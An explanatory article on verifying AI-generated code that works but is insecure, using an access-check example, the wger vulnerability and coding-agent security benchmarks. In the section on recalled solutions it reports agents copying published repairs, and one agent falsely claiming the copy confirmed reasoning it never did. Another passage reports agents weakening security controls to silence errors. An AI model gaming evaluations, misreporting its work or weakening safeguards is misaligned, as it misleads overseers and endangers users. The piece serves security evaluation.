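# Verifying nearly correct machine-generated code where security depends on it

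## What nearly correct code is and how it differs from an ordinary bug

Nearly correct code meets its functional requirements but breaks a security requirement on some inputs or in some states. Programmers have always written some code like this, and language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, now write it too, in applications, in repairs for known vulnerabilities, and in the configuration files that control who can access a company's data. Whoever verifies such code has to find out whether an attacker could make it do something it must never do, which is a different job from checking whether it works.

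Suppose a company keeps documents for many client organisations on one server. Every user and every document carries an organisation number, and users may read only their own organisation's documents. That is a rule of access control, the general name for the rules and checks that decide who may do what to which data. A developer asks a model for the check and gets this:

```python
def can_read(user, document):
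    return user.org_id == document.org_id
```

The field `org_id` is younger than the database. Users and documents that came over from an older system have no organisation, and Python represents the missing value as `None`. Since `None == None` is true in Python, every user without an organisation may read every document without one, whichever client it belongs to. The developer's tests look like this:

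```python
assert can_read(User(org_id=7), Document(org_id=7))
assert not can_read(User(org_id=7), Document(org_id=8))
assert not can_read(User(org_id=7), Document(org_id=None))
assert not can_read(User(org_id=None), Document(org_id=7))
```

All four tests pass. They cover an ordinary permitted request, an ordinary refused one, and two cases with a missing value that many testers would leave out. The first test alone executes every line of the function, so a test coverage tool reports 100%. Only a test with `None` on both sides fails, and a tester is unlikely to write it without having already thought of the fault.

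Anyone whose account has an empty organisation field can exploit it. That might be a former customer whose old account still works, or any stranger who signs up if registration leaves the field blank until an administrator fills it in. The attacker needs only a login and some document numbers to try. The fix is one added condition, `user.org_id is not None and ...`.

The same fault turned up in May 2026 in wger, a free workout and fitness manager. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-43948* (2026), an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, two of the program's pages refused a request if the requester's gym differed from that of the account to be changed. If neither had a gym, the check passed. A user who had permission to manage gyms but no gym of their own could therefore reset the password of any other user without a gym, and the server included the new password in its reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-43948*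 (2026), another database's entry for the same flaw, rates its severity 9.9 out of 10.

### Two kinds of correctness

Functional correctness means that the code does what somebody asked for when people use it as intended, which is usually judged with a test suite. Security correctness means that no input or sequence of actions available to an attacker can make the code do something it must never do. `can_read` is functionally correct but lacks security correctness.

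Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, built a benchmark of 119 programming tasks around this distinction. Each task has one set of tests for function and another for security. To check the tests, the researchers wrote one solution for each task that passes all of them and at least one that passes every functional test but fails a security test. The second kind is deliberately written nearly correct code, and it shows that the functional tests for each task cannot replace the security tests. Security tests alone are also insufficient because, as Peng and colleagues point out, a model could avoid every vulnerability by writing a program that does nothing.

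*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) counts a sample as secure only if it passes all its functional tests and no exploit test succeeds against it. That is a sensible label for an experiment, but a sample that resists every exploit test may still be vulnerable to an attack the tests don't cover.

An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right. It can be an expected output, a rule, a reference program or a person. In the four tests above, the oracle is the expected answer, true or false. The returned answer often doesn't reveal a security flaw. For example, a search page may return the right results while also running a database command that an attacker hid in the search term (an SQL injection). Peng and colleagues therefore also check how long the code runs, whether it accesses memory it shouldn't,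 and what it does to stored data.

An oracle checks code against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do and must never do. Most requests to a model include only what the code must do. For example, "Let users read their organisation's documents" describes what is permitted but doesn't define what an empty field means. Peng and colleagues deliberately left all hints about security out of their task descriptions, to imitate a user who knows or cares little about vulnerabilities. With requests like these, the list of forbidden outcomes has to come from somewhere else.

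### How a security error differs from an ordinary bug

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, gave the central idea the name many security engineers still use. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish who they are talking to. These protocols are hard to get right, even though they may have only two to five messages. A disastrous flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and another lasted seventeen years in a protocol that Needham had helped to design.

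"Programming Satan's Computer" explains that security protocols are hard to get right because an opponent who controls the network can alter messages at will. It is as if the programmer were working with a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier uses the idea of Satan's computer to separate security from reliability. A reliable program has to survive the random errors and mistakes of what he calls Murphy's computer, while a secure one has to survive errors that an opponent causes deliberately.

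Users trigger an ordinary bug by chance, but an attacker can deliberately create the input that triggers a security flaw. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while the mainframes were busy overnight. The bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine compared it with what the customer typed. The machine accepted right PINs and rejected wrong ones, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine put somebody else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. A customer with an unaltered card could have used those machines for years without triggering the fault.

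Nobody reports such a fault, either. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a university text, illustrates this with two goals. The first is that Alice can read a file. The designer can check this by asking her to try, and she will complain if it ever stops working. The second is that Lucifer cannot read the file. If a mistake lets him read it, he has no reason to mention it. A security error that causes no crash, failed test, alert or user complaint is a silent failure.

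In the document example, the faulty check lets users from the old system open their own old documents, so they have no reason to complain. If a developer adds the missing condition without also filling in the empty fields, those users lose access to their files and call the help desk. A developer who relied on user reports would conclude that the secure version was the broken one. Logs are of limited help because the server records the attacker's access as an authorised request.

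A feature request covers a few cases, while a security requirement covers every case. LibreTexts describes a system as a map of states connected by steps, with one state marked "bad". The defender has to block every path to that state, but the attacker needs only one. A single counterexample, meaning a concrete input on which the code breaks its specification, shows that the code is insecure, but a long search that finds none mostly leaves the question open.

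"All inputs" also includes parts of the input that the designer did not think worth protecting. Anderson and Needham mention a prepayment electricity meter that ran on tokens bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of credit on the token against tampering, but not the tariff code next to it. Fraudsters could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever. Testing how well the credit was protected, however thoroughly, would not have found this flaw.

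The last difference is that reviewers look again at code that fails to run but tend to approve code that runs, has sensible variable names and passes its tests. Peng and colleagues observe that vulnerabilities in working code often go unnoticed, especially by developers without security training. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, an article by the security consultancy SRLabs, calls generated code "locally plausible", meaning that each piece looks right in its immediate context.

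It is less certain how far fluency lowers suspicion. SRLabs quotes a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. So distrust does not reliably lead to checking. The survey relies on developers' own reports, though, and does not measure what they miss.

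Siddiq and colleagues generated 36,000 code samples with three models on 100 security-sensitive tasks and compared the models' confidence in each sample with the test results. The models were often overconfident. The researchers use the term "false trust" for a confidence of 0.8 or more in code that fails, reasoning that developers are most likely to accept such code without further review. They assumed this and did not observe any developers. Two of the models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) were also well behind the frontier by the time the study appeared.

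### Average case and worst case

People usually gain confidence in a program by running it many times. Suppose a tester sends the document server 3,000 random requests and finds no wrong answers, using an oracle that would recognise one. If a fraction *p* of such requests fails, the probability of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^3000. This equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 3/3,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

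Under the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on an event's probability is 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality based on their own series of operations.

The result is useful for an ordinary bug. If customers send requests like the tester's, fewer than one in a thousand will go wrong, and the company can decide whether to accept that rate. But the limit holds only for requests drawn from the same distribution as the tester's.

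Suppose one user in a hundred and one document in a hundred have no organisation, and the tester picks both at random. Both fields are then empty in one request out of 10,000. The chance that 3,000 requests never include this combination is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. The tester's statement is true, since 1 in 10,000 is below 1 in 1,000. But the attacker logs in to an account without an organisation, requests documents without one, and succeeds every time.

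The tester and the attacker care about different quantities. Let fail(*x*) be 1 if the code gives a forbidden answer to request *x* and 0 otherwise, and let *D*(*x*) be the probability that the tester draws *x*. The tester estimates the average of fail(*x*), which is the sum of *D*(*x*) · fail(*x*) over all requests. The attacker cares about the maximum of fail(*x*) over the requests they can send, which is 1 if any of those requests fails. More random tests tighten the limit on the average but do not limit the maximum.

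If the test generator picks organisation numbers between 1 and 500, it never produces `None`, so three million clean requests provide no more evidence about this fault than three thousand did.

### Failing open and failing closed

Attackers can sometimes choose the conditions under which a check runs as well as its input. Every check depends on things that may be missing, such as a field in a record or a reply from another server. Code fails open if it allows a request when a check cannot be completed, and fails closed if it refuses. `can_read` fails open in a way that is easy to miss, because its comparison returns true without an error when the information needed for the decision is missing.

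MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covers designs that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than necessary. It attributes this to a desire to "fail functional", which keeps things running and support costs down. One of its examples is the network switch, which normally uses a table to send each message only to the machine that should receive it. When the table overflows, some switches send the traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's. An attacker can trigger this overflow at will by sending forged messages.

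Failing closed also makes faults easier to notice. When code wrongly refuses a request, the user complains and somebody fixes it, but a fault that wrongly allows requests can remain for years. Refusal is not always safe, however. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that the rule depends on the hypothesis that "denied access" is a safe state, which made sense for systems whose whole purpose was the use of stored information. A medicine cabinet that fails closed during an emergency may cause harm by locking out a nurse. The specification should therefore define which state is safe for the particular system.

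### People make the same errors

People make the same kind of error in code as machines do. People designed the cash machines, the electricity meter and the protocols with the long-lived flaws, and the wger check would have been equally wrong whoever or whatever wrote it. Siddiq and colleagues note that models learn from public code, which contains insecure habits as well as secure ones. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models produced insecure code particularly in situations where human developers also tend to. Without a human comparison, a benchmark that counts insecure programs from models does not show that people would have done better. Machine-generated code differs in the setting in which somebody has to catch the error.

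The most obvious change is the volume of code. SRLabs argues that code and the work of reviewing it are growing faster than security teams' capacity. The firm sells code audits, so it has an interest in this claim, but it also says explicitly that the problem is not that AI makes code worse. If a team produces three times as many lines at the old error rate and has the same hours for review, it must either read each line in a third of the time or leave two thirds unread.

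The same mistake can also recur within one project, as the `None` comparison did in wger. GitLab's follow-up notice, *GHSA-mw8f-w6p8-xrf4* (2026), describes a repair that moved the comparison into one helper function for all five pages known to share the check. VulnCheck's *wger Incomplete Authorization Fix Cross-Tenant Account Deletion* then reported three pages in another file that still had the old comparison, which let gym staff without a gym delete, lock or unlock the accounts of other users without one. The repair was itself nearly correct, and such cases are why researchers call a patch that passes the available tests merely "plausible".

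A programmer may copy a bad habit from one file to the next, but a model may give much the same flawed answer to thousands of unconnected developers. If it does, an attacker who understands one instance of the flaw knows what to look for in other people's software. Defenders can run the same search if they know the instances exist.

Intent is also harder to establish for generated code. If a colleague wrote the check, a reviewer can ask whether users without an organisation were meant to share documents. The answer may be "no, I forgot about those" or "yes, they are all test accounts", and either one settles what the check should do. A model will also answer, but its answer is new text, not evidence that anyone decided the matter. SRLabs considers the lack of a "human-owned explanation of intent" the most serious gap in generated business logic, because reviewers must reconstruct what a change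 is for before they can judge whether it is safe.

Human authors also forget and change jobs, so this difference is one of degree. It grows when a coding agent (a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop with little supervision) writes both the function and its tests. If the agent has misread the request, the tests are likely to contain the same misreading and pass.

The remedy Anderson and Needham proposed for protocols, the explicitness principle, applies here with little change. The principle is that designers should state their assumptions and goals, and that each message should contain whatever its meaning depends on. In their experience, most of the work in formal analysis was writing the protocol down precisely, and after that any bug was usually obvious. Similarly, the missing condition in `can_read` is hard to overlook once somebody has written "a user without an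 organisation may read nothing".

### When partial protection is worth having

A defence with a hole in it can still be useful. A spam filter that stops 95% of unwanted mail is a good filter, because the harm grows with the number of messages that get through. A limit on login attempts can turn an hour's guessing into years, even though the password can still be guessed. Whether a hole matters also depends on what surrounds it. Anderson and Needham say that one of their own improved protocols might be overkill in some applications, since an attacker able to manipulate the network could instead take over a session after the login.

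Layers help in a similar way. If each of two checks misses one attack in ten, and they miss different attacks independently of each other, one attack in a hundred gets past both. That figure depends on the checks being independent. Two checks that both read the empty `org_id` field fail together, so the second adds nothing. In wger, requiring the permission to manage gyms was a real layer that kept most users out. OSV still rated the flaw 9.9, because anyone who had the permission and no gym could take over another account with a single request.

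The argument from attackers' effort also has a weakness, because often only the first attacker has to make that effort. An expert may need a month to find an attack that others can then repeat in a minute. The man who discovered the cash-machine trick taught it to other criminals. In one pay-television system that Anderson and Needham describe, a single subscriber with a valid card could post a log of its messages on the internet, and anyone who had recorded the encrypted programme could then decrypt it.

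Partial protection is least useful when a single check protects something an attacker needs to reach only once. A filter that stops 99% of random hostile inputs lets one through after about a hundred tries on average if the attacker can keep trying, and on the first try if the attacker has read the code. `can_read` is the only check protecting other clients' documents, and fixing it cannot undo the leak once a stranger has copied them.

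## How often generated code works but is insecure

In September 2026, the best coding agent on a benchmark of security-sensitive tasks produced working code for 87% of them, and 57% of that working code had the security flaw the task was designed to test for. A reviewer can use 57% as a starting estimate for generated code that handles something an attacker wants. The estimate is too high for programming work in general, and it counts only one known flaw per task.

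### Testing the same program twice

A joint benchmark checks whether each program a model writes works and whether it is secure. Researchers can check security with a set of tests or with a live exploit, which is an attack they run against the finished program. A program counts as secure only if it also works.

Early benchmarks used small or self-contained programs. Tasks in CWEval (Peng et al., early 2025) need about ten lines of code in a single file. In BaxBench (Vero et al.), published around the same time, models write the whole server side of a web application. Attacks designed by experts succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

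*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that tests adding features to large existing programs, which neither of the previous two benchmarks covers. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to a model and accepting the result with little review. SusVibes has 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects, and in every case a human programmer had once written the feature with a vulnerability in it.

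To make a task, the researchers take the version of the code just before the commit (a recorded change to the code) that repaired the vulnerability. An agent deletes the whole feature that contained the flaw. A second agent, instructed not to mention security, writes a request for the missing feature. A third compares the request with the repaired code line by line. If the repair includes anything that the request doesn't cover, the process starts again with a larger deletion, so that the hidden tests never require behaviour that a good programmer could not have inferred.

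The functional tests were already in the project, and its developers added the security tests with the repair. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the version of the project without the feature failed, the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. The functional tests for every task are therefore known to miss the flaw.

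Tests written for one repair may reject a different repair that is just as safe. Five software engineers therefore reviewed the security tests of the 200 tasks left at that point. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original developer's solution and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After rewriting and a second check, 186 tasks remained.

The average task requires changing 175 lines in a project of 236,000. It comes with about 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, all aimed at the historical flaw. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to cover every kind of attack.

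### What SusVibes found

The researchers tested four models in three harnesses, the software that lets a model read files, edit them and run commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness had the highest share of working solutions, at 57.0% (about 106 tasks). Of all its solutions, 11.8% (22 tasks) both worked and were secure.

People can calculate three different percentages from such a result. Let *F* be the share of tasks with a working solution and *S* the share with a working and secure solution.

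- 1 − *S* = 88.2% is the share of tasks without a secure, working solution. It includes all the solutions that simply failed, which a developer would have noticed.
- *F* − *S* = 45.2% is the share of all tasks that ended in nearly correct code.
- 1 − *S*/*F* = 79.3% is the share of working solutions that were insecure.

Someone whose code has passed its functional tests needs the last of these figures, which ranged from 59% to 86% across the twelve combinations of model and harness.

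One of the failures involved aiohttp_session, a library that keeps users of a website logged in. The agent had to write the code that restores a session from stored data. Its code read the session's start time and stored the site's maximum session age, but never compared the two. Users can log in and stay logged in, but a thief who copied a session cookie months ago can still use it. Only a test that presents an expired session would reveal the fault.

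Working solutions were less often secure when the task required larger changes. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent completed ten of the 33 tasks whose reference solution touched more than two files, and one of those ten solutions was secure. The exact proportion means little with so few tasks. On single-file tasks, about 20 of 87 working solutions were secure.

### Asking the model to be careful

The feature requests do not mention security, but the standard prompt used for these scores told every agent to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The researchers then tried two stronger instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet.

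In one test, the agent first had to pick the relevant weaknesses from a list of the types that SusVibes covers, then write code with those in mind. The share of all tasks solved securely rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share with working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In the other test, the prompt named the right weakness type. From the same baseline, the share solved securely rose to 15.1% and the share with working solutions fell to 55.4%, so about 73% of the working solutions were still insecure.

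The gains amount to five or six tasks out of 186, or about three percentage points. That is hardly larger than the uncertainty in such scores, which Endor Labs, a security company that runs its own tests on these tasks, puts at two to three points because the same agent gives different answers on different runs.

A model may also identify a weakness and still fail to avoid it. When the agent chose its own list of weakness types, it picked about seven per task, where on average only 1.1 were correct. Its lists included 56% of the right types for working solutions that were insecure and 67% for those that were secure. Naming the weakness helps a little, but the agent still has to find where it applies in the program.

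There is some evidence that more specific instructions work better. Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training and publishes security rules for coding agents, reported in November 2026 that vague instructions did little, while curated rules cut its measure of risk by up to 70%. The average reduction was 54% for the less risky half of the models and 34% for the rest. The company was testing its own product, and even a 70% cut leaves some vulnerabilities in the code.

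### Newer models on the same tasks

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and later models score much higher. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, also called the Agent Security League, is a public leaderboard that uses a 200-task version of SusVibes. As in the original study, the prompt includes an instruction to follow security practices but doesn't mention that a vulnerability once existed. Endor Labs advertises a security product for coding agents on the same page, so it benefits if the scores alarm readers. But the benchmark's tasks and basic method come from the university researchers.

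*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives the September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, along with results for three earlier models. The last two columns below can be calculated from the first two.

| Harness and model | Works (*F*) | Works and is secure (*S*) | Insecure share of working code | Nearly correct, share of all tasks |
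|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% | 45% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (Haynes) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 (Haynes) | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 (Haynes) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% | 41% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (Haynes) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (Haynes) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% | 50% |

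Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, 67 of which were secure, a large improvement on Claude 4 Sonnet. But the last column shows that the newest model in the table wrote nearly correct code for a larger share of all its tasks than the oldest did. Many tasks on which an older model would have visibly failed now end in code that works but has a vulnerability. A team that used to discard a third of what its agent wrote now has reason to keep almost all of it.

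Haynes points out that Astra and Fable 5.1 come from different laboratories and run in different harnesses, yet their secure shares are within 1.4 points of each other. He suspects that the figure reflects the problem more than any one model. The data are weak evidence for this. If the 156 working solutions were a random sample of such work, the 95% range for the insecure share would be about 49% to 65%, so a 1.4-point difference between two models could easily be chance. Opus 5 had already reached the same share, and Fable 5.1 leads it because more of its programs work.

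Small differences between published figures don't matter. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9%, while Haynes gives 37.4%. The difference is one task out of about 179.

### Why the insecure share can mislead

The share of working code that is insecure depends on which tasks a model solved. In the original study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest insecure share of any combination, 59%, but it completed only a fifth of the tasks in that harness. If those were the easier tasks, it had fewer chances to make security mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the models only on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better, with 30% of its solutions secure against 18% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but the gap was narrower than in the raw shares.

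The same problem affects a later result. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of this model's solutions because the model had recalled the published repair from its training. These scores (SecPass is *S* and FuncPass is *F*) imply that 43% of the remaining working solutions were insecure. That share is much lower than Fable 5.1's, but it is not evidence that Fable 5.2 writes safer code, because the secure score hardly changed while the working score fell by 22 points after the removals.

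Recall is a problem for any benchmark that uses public vulnerabilities, because the repairs are public too. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a June 2026 audit of the League that confirmed 182 cases of cheating, which in this benchmark means obtaining an existing repair instead of working one out. In 137 of them, the model had reproduced the repair from memory. The evidence was long comments copied word for word, or a vulnerability's official number that nobody had mentioned to the agent.

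Other agents found an existing fix. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the repaired library in the working folder and printed the function it needed. It wrote that the copy confirmed its earlier reasoning, although its log contained no such reasoning, and then copied the function character for character. Researchers at Northwestern University saw similar behaviour in agents that repair known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes one that fetched the published repair from the web within its first four actions.

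The effect of recalled solutions on the scores depends on the model. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports scores with and without them. For Opus 5, the insecure share of working code is 50% with recalled solutions and 56% without them. For Fable 5.1, the shares are 56% and 57%. A developer who rebuilds part of a famous open-source library may benefit from recall, but a company's private code has no published repair to recall, so the scores without recalled solutions are the better guide there. The sorting is imperfect because a language model makes the final decision on each suspicious case.

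The June audit also found scoring mistakes. The scoring script counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. In a task from the image library Pillow, it allowed up to three failures. One agent's solution failed two tests, so the script marked it secure, but one of the two was the security test. In other tasks, the script marked solutions insecure even though they had passed the security tests. After Compagna corrected for both scoring errors and cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% secure to 14.5%, while GPT-5.4 in Codex gained 4.5 points. Every entry on the leaderboard still produced working code far more often than secure code.

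### Other languages and other kinds of task

SusVibes contains only Python projects. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) uses 105 tasks in C and C++, where a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. The tasks recreate the points at which vulnerabilities first entered the code of 41 real projects. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of cases. Low scores are therefore not limited to Python or to one group's way of building tasks.

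Veracode, another security company, found lower failure rates in a narrower test. Its October 2026 report, described in TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, covers 18 models, four programming languages and four types of flaw. On average, 38% of the generated code was vulnerable, down from 44% in the previous report, and the best two models failed on 27% of tasks. Most of the progress was on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. Veracode calls this the easiest flaw to fix by recognising a pattern. Models made no such progress on flaws that require following data through several functions, such as forged entries in a log file.

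The tasks in SusVibes cover 79 weakness types in large existing programs, and many of the flaws have no single line that looks wrong. In the Vyper compiler, for example, one flaw came from storing an array's length before copying its contents. The secure version copies the contents first, and Haynes notes that the project's functional tests pass either way.

### The software around the model

Each leaderboard row gives the result for a model in a particular harness, and the harness can affect the scores a good deal. On the June board, GPT-5.5 produced working code for 84.9% of tasks in the Cursor editor and 62.6% in Codex, but its secure scores were almost the same (24.0% and 22.4%). Claude Opus 4.8's working scores in Cursor and Claude Code were within two points of each other, but its secure score was 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code. A company that sees a score for Opus 4.8 in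 a sales document therefore needs to know which harness was used.

Different combinations also succeed on different tasks. When Endor Labs pooled the results of 13 early combinations, at least one produced working code for 90.5% of the tasks, but at least one produced a secure solution for only 33.0%. For 22 tasks, exactly one combination found a secure solution. Running several agents would therefore solve more tasks securely than running one, but someone would still have to identify the secure solutions.

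For programs written from scratch, the web framework (the ready-made code a web application is built on) may explain much of the difference in security between agents. Django's templates, for example, convert user-supplied text into harmless characters by default before putting it on a page. An agent that uses Django gets this protection against cross-site scripting without reasoning about attackers, while one that assembles pages by hand has to add it every time. If each agent chooses its own framework, differences in their security partly reflect the frameworks' defaults.

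Comparing models within the same framework separates the model's effect on security from the framework's. When Secure Code Warrior compared more than 30 models within each of 11 frameworks, 15 models came first or tied for first in at least one, which suggests that no single model is the safe choice for every framework. SusVibes avoids the problem because its agents work in existing projects, where the framework is already chosen. Framework defaults also don't enforce rules specific to one application, such as a rule that a user without an organisation may read no documents.

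### From benchmark tasks to everyday work

The most serious limit on the 57% figure is how the tasks were chosen. SusVibes includes only tasks on which a human programmer wrote a vulnerability, so the insecure share of the original human code is 100% by construction. The benchmark therefore cannot show that models are worse than people at writing secure code, or how often they write insecure code in ordinary programming, most of which contains no security pitfall of this kind.

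Comparisons with human programmers outside the benchmarks are rough. Secure Code Warrior counted between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in programs written by the models it tested, and compared this with a figure of about 0.08 from Stanford research on code that people had committed without AI. The best model's rate is about three times the human rate, but the company says that the methods differ, and such counts depend heavily on what the counter looks for and how thoroughly.

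The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, looks for published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. It traces each vulnerability through the program's version history to the commit that introduced it, then checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line that the tool added. This shows that the problem occurs in real software. The count is bound to be too low, because many tools leave no such mark, developers can delete it, and a flaw enters the public lists only after somebody has found and reported it, which may take years for a silent failure. The count also can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how much AI-written code is in use without a known flaw.

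The benchmark results are most useful for judging a single change when it resembles the benchmark tasks, as does code that checks passwords, restores sessions, follows redirects, parses files from strangers or decides who may see what. If a current agent wrote such code and it has passed only functional tests, it is reasonable to assume about an even chance that it contains a serious flaw until somebody has looked for one. This estimate is slightly below the measured 57% because the benchmark tasks involve mistakes that programmers have already made, and not every password check invites such a mistake. At even odds, the chance that five independent changes of this sort are all free of serious flaws is about 3%.

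If one working change in ten touches something an attacker would want, and half of those are flawed, about 5% of all working changes will be insecure for that reason, plus any flawed ones among the other nine tenths. A team that makes 200 working changes a month would then have about ten insecure changes to find in the first group, and it can narrow the search by first picking out the twenty or so changes that belong to that group.

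## Checking access rules in application code

Access control is the most common weak point in applications that language models write from start to finish. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 such applications live on the internet and found missing or faulty access checks in 64% of them.

General-purpose tools rarely find these flaws, because the same code can be right in one application and wrong in another. Whoever checks the code first has to know the application's own rule. A page that shows any invoice to any logged-in user is correct in a program where colleagues share all their invoices, but a serious leak in accounting software with many customers. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used static analysers (tools that look for faults in source code without running it), on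 30 access-control flaws published in 2025 or later. Semgrep alone reported 6,398 possible problems in the affected programs, but neither tool reported any of the 30 flaws.

### What the study of live applications found

Deng and colleagues started from public code that carried traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description. They kept an application only if an AI tool had written the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. That left 9,041 applications, of which 984 were web applications that anyone could reach online. The researchers selected 200 of those 984 at random.

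Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 raw findings. Merging duplicates left 2,125. Another agent then sent harmless requests to the live site to check whether an attacker could trigger each flaw, which left 1,287. Two authors independently reviewed these and counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, leaving 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications.

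Access control accounted for 339 of the vulnerabilities. The researchers rated 79% of these as high or critical, compared with 66% of all the vulnerabilities. They found 261 in server code, 77 in code that runs in the browser and one in a configuration file.

Like the benchmarks, the study does not compare its results with code written by people. Its count may also be somewhat low. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found no new flaws, but by the rule of three, up to about 15% of the applications could still have an overlooked flaw.

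In more than half of the vulnerabilities (658), the code broke a security rule that the user's request had not mentioned. Another 110 arose because the agent added a protection in one place but not in others. In 100 more, the agent made an error message go away by weakening a security control.

To test whether better requests help, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored the code to its state before each one, and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short request in a non-expert's words, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller effect from stronger security instructions, perhaps because their standard prompt already asked for good security practice. In Deng and colleagues' test, a detailed technical request raised the rate to 45.7%. From the agents' logs, they concluded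 that the agent followed the details literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A long list of features that leaves out what the code must refuse may therefore be worse than a short request.

### Writing the rule down first

It is best to write down who may do what before opening the code, because someone who starts with the code can easily assume that whatever it does is the rule.

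The document server in our example now has five actions: read, edit, share, delete and export. Members may do all five on their own documents and may read their organisation's documents. Managers may do all five on their own documents and their organisation's. Nobody may access another organisation's documents, and visitors, who have not logged in, may not perform any of the actions.

| Who | Whose document | Read | Edit | Share | Delete | Export |
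|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | anyone's | no | no | no | no | no |
| Member | own | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Member | colleague's | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Member | other organisation's | no | no | no | no | no |
| Manager | own | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Manager | colleague's | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Manager | other organisation's | no | no | no | no | no |

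Seven rows and five actions make 35 cases, of which the rule allows 16 and denies 19. A developer who wants to know whether the features work will try the 16 allowed cases. A test suite that contains only those cases doesn't test any denials, so an access function that is just `return True` passes it.

Filling in the table also reveals gaps in the original wording. Suppose a member moves from organisation 7 to organisation 8. She may do everything with her own documents but may not access another organisation's, and the documents she wrote in her old job fall under both rules. Somebody responsible for the product has to decide which rule takes priority. Here the rule about other organisations does, so "own" means a document that the user wrote and that belongs to her current organisation.

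There is some evidence that this order of work helps. Duarte and colleagues' tool, ABSENTIA, makes a language model list every route in an application (each kind of request the server accepts, such as "delete document"). For each route, the model writes down what the application must guarantee, finds the code that should enforce it, and tries to describe a request that would break it. The tool found 19 of the 30 flaws. Without these steps, the same model found three and usually stopped early, treating the search as complete. Most of the improvement came from covering every route. Stating the guarantee first cut the number of reports by a third without losing any of the flaws. A second model confirmed only 51% of the tool's findings, so a person still has to check each one.

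### Five common errors

**Checking login but not ownership.** In this Python code, the lines that begin with `@` attach a web address and a login check to the function below them.

```python
@app.get("/documents/<int:doc_id>")
@login_required
def read_document(doc_id):
    return Document.query.get(doc_id).to_json()
```

If code doesn't check who owns a document, any logged-in user can read it by changing the number in the web address. Half of the 30 flaws that Duarte and colleagues collected were primarily of this type. SC Media's *Lovable AI coding platform faces scrutiny over data exposure* reports that Lovable's own platform had such a flaw in 2026. A researcher reported that he could access other users' source code and database credentials from a free account because the routes did not check who owned the data.

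**Leaving the check off a side route.** Suppose a developer repairs `read_document`. The export route fetches documents for itself, so the repair doesn't affect it:

```python
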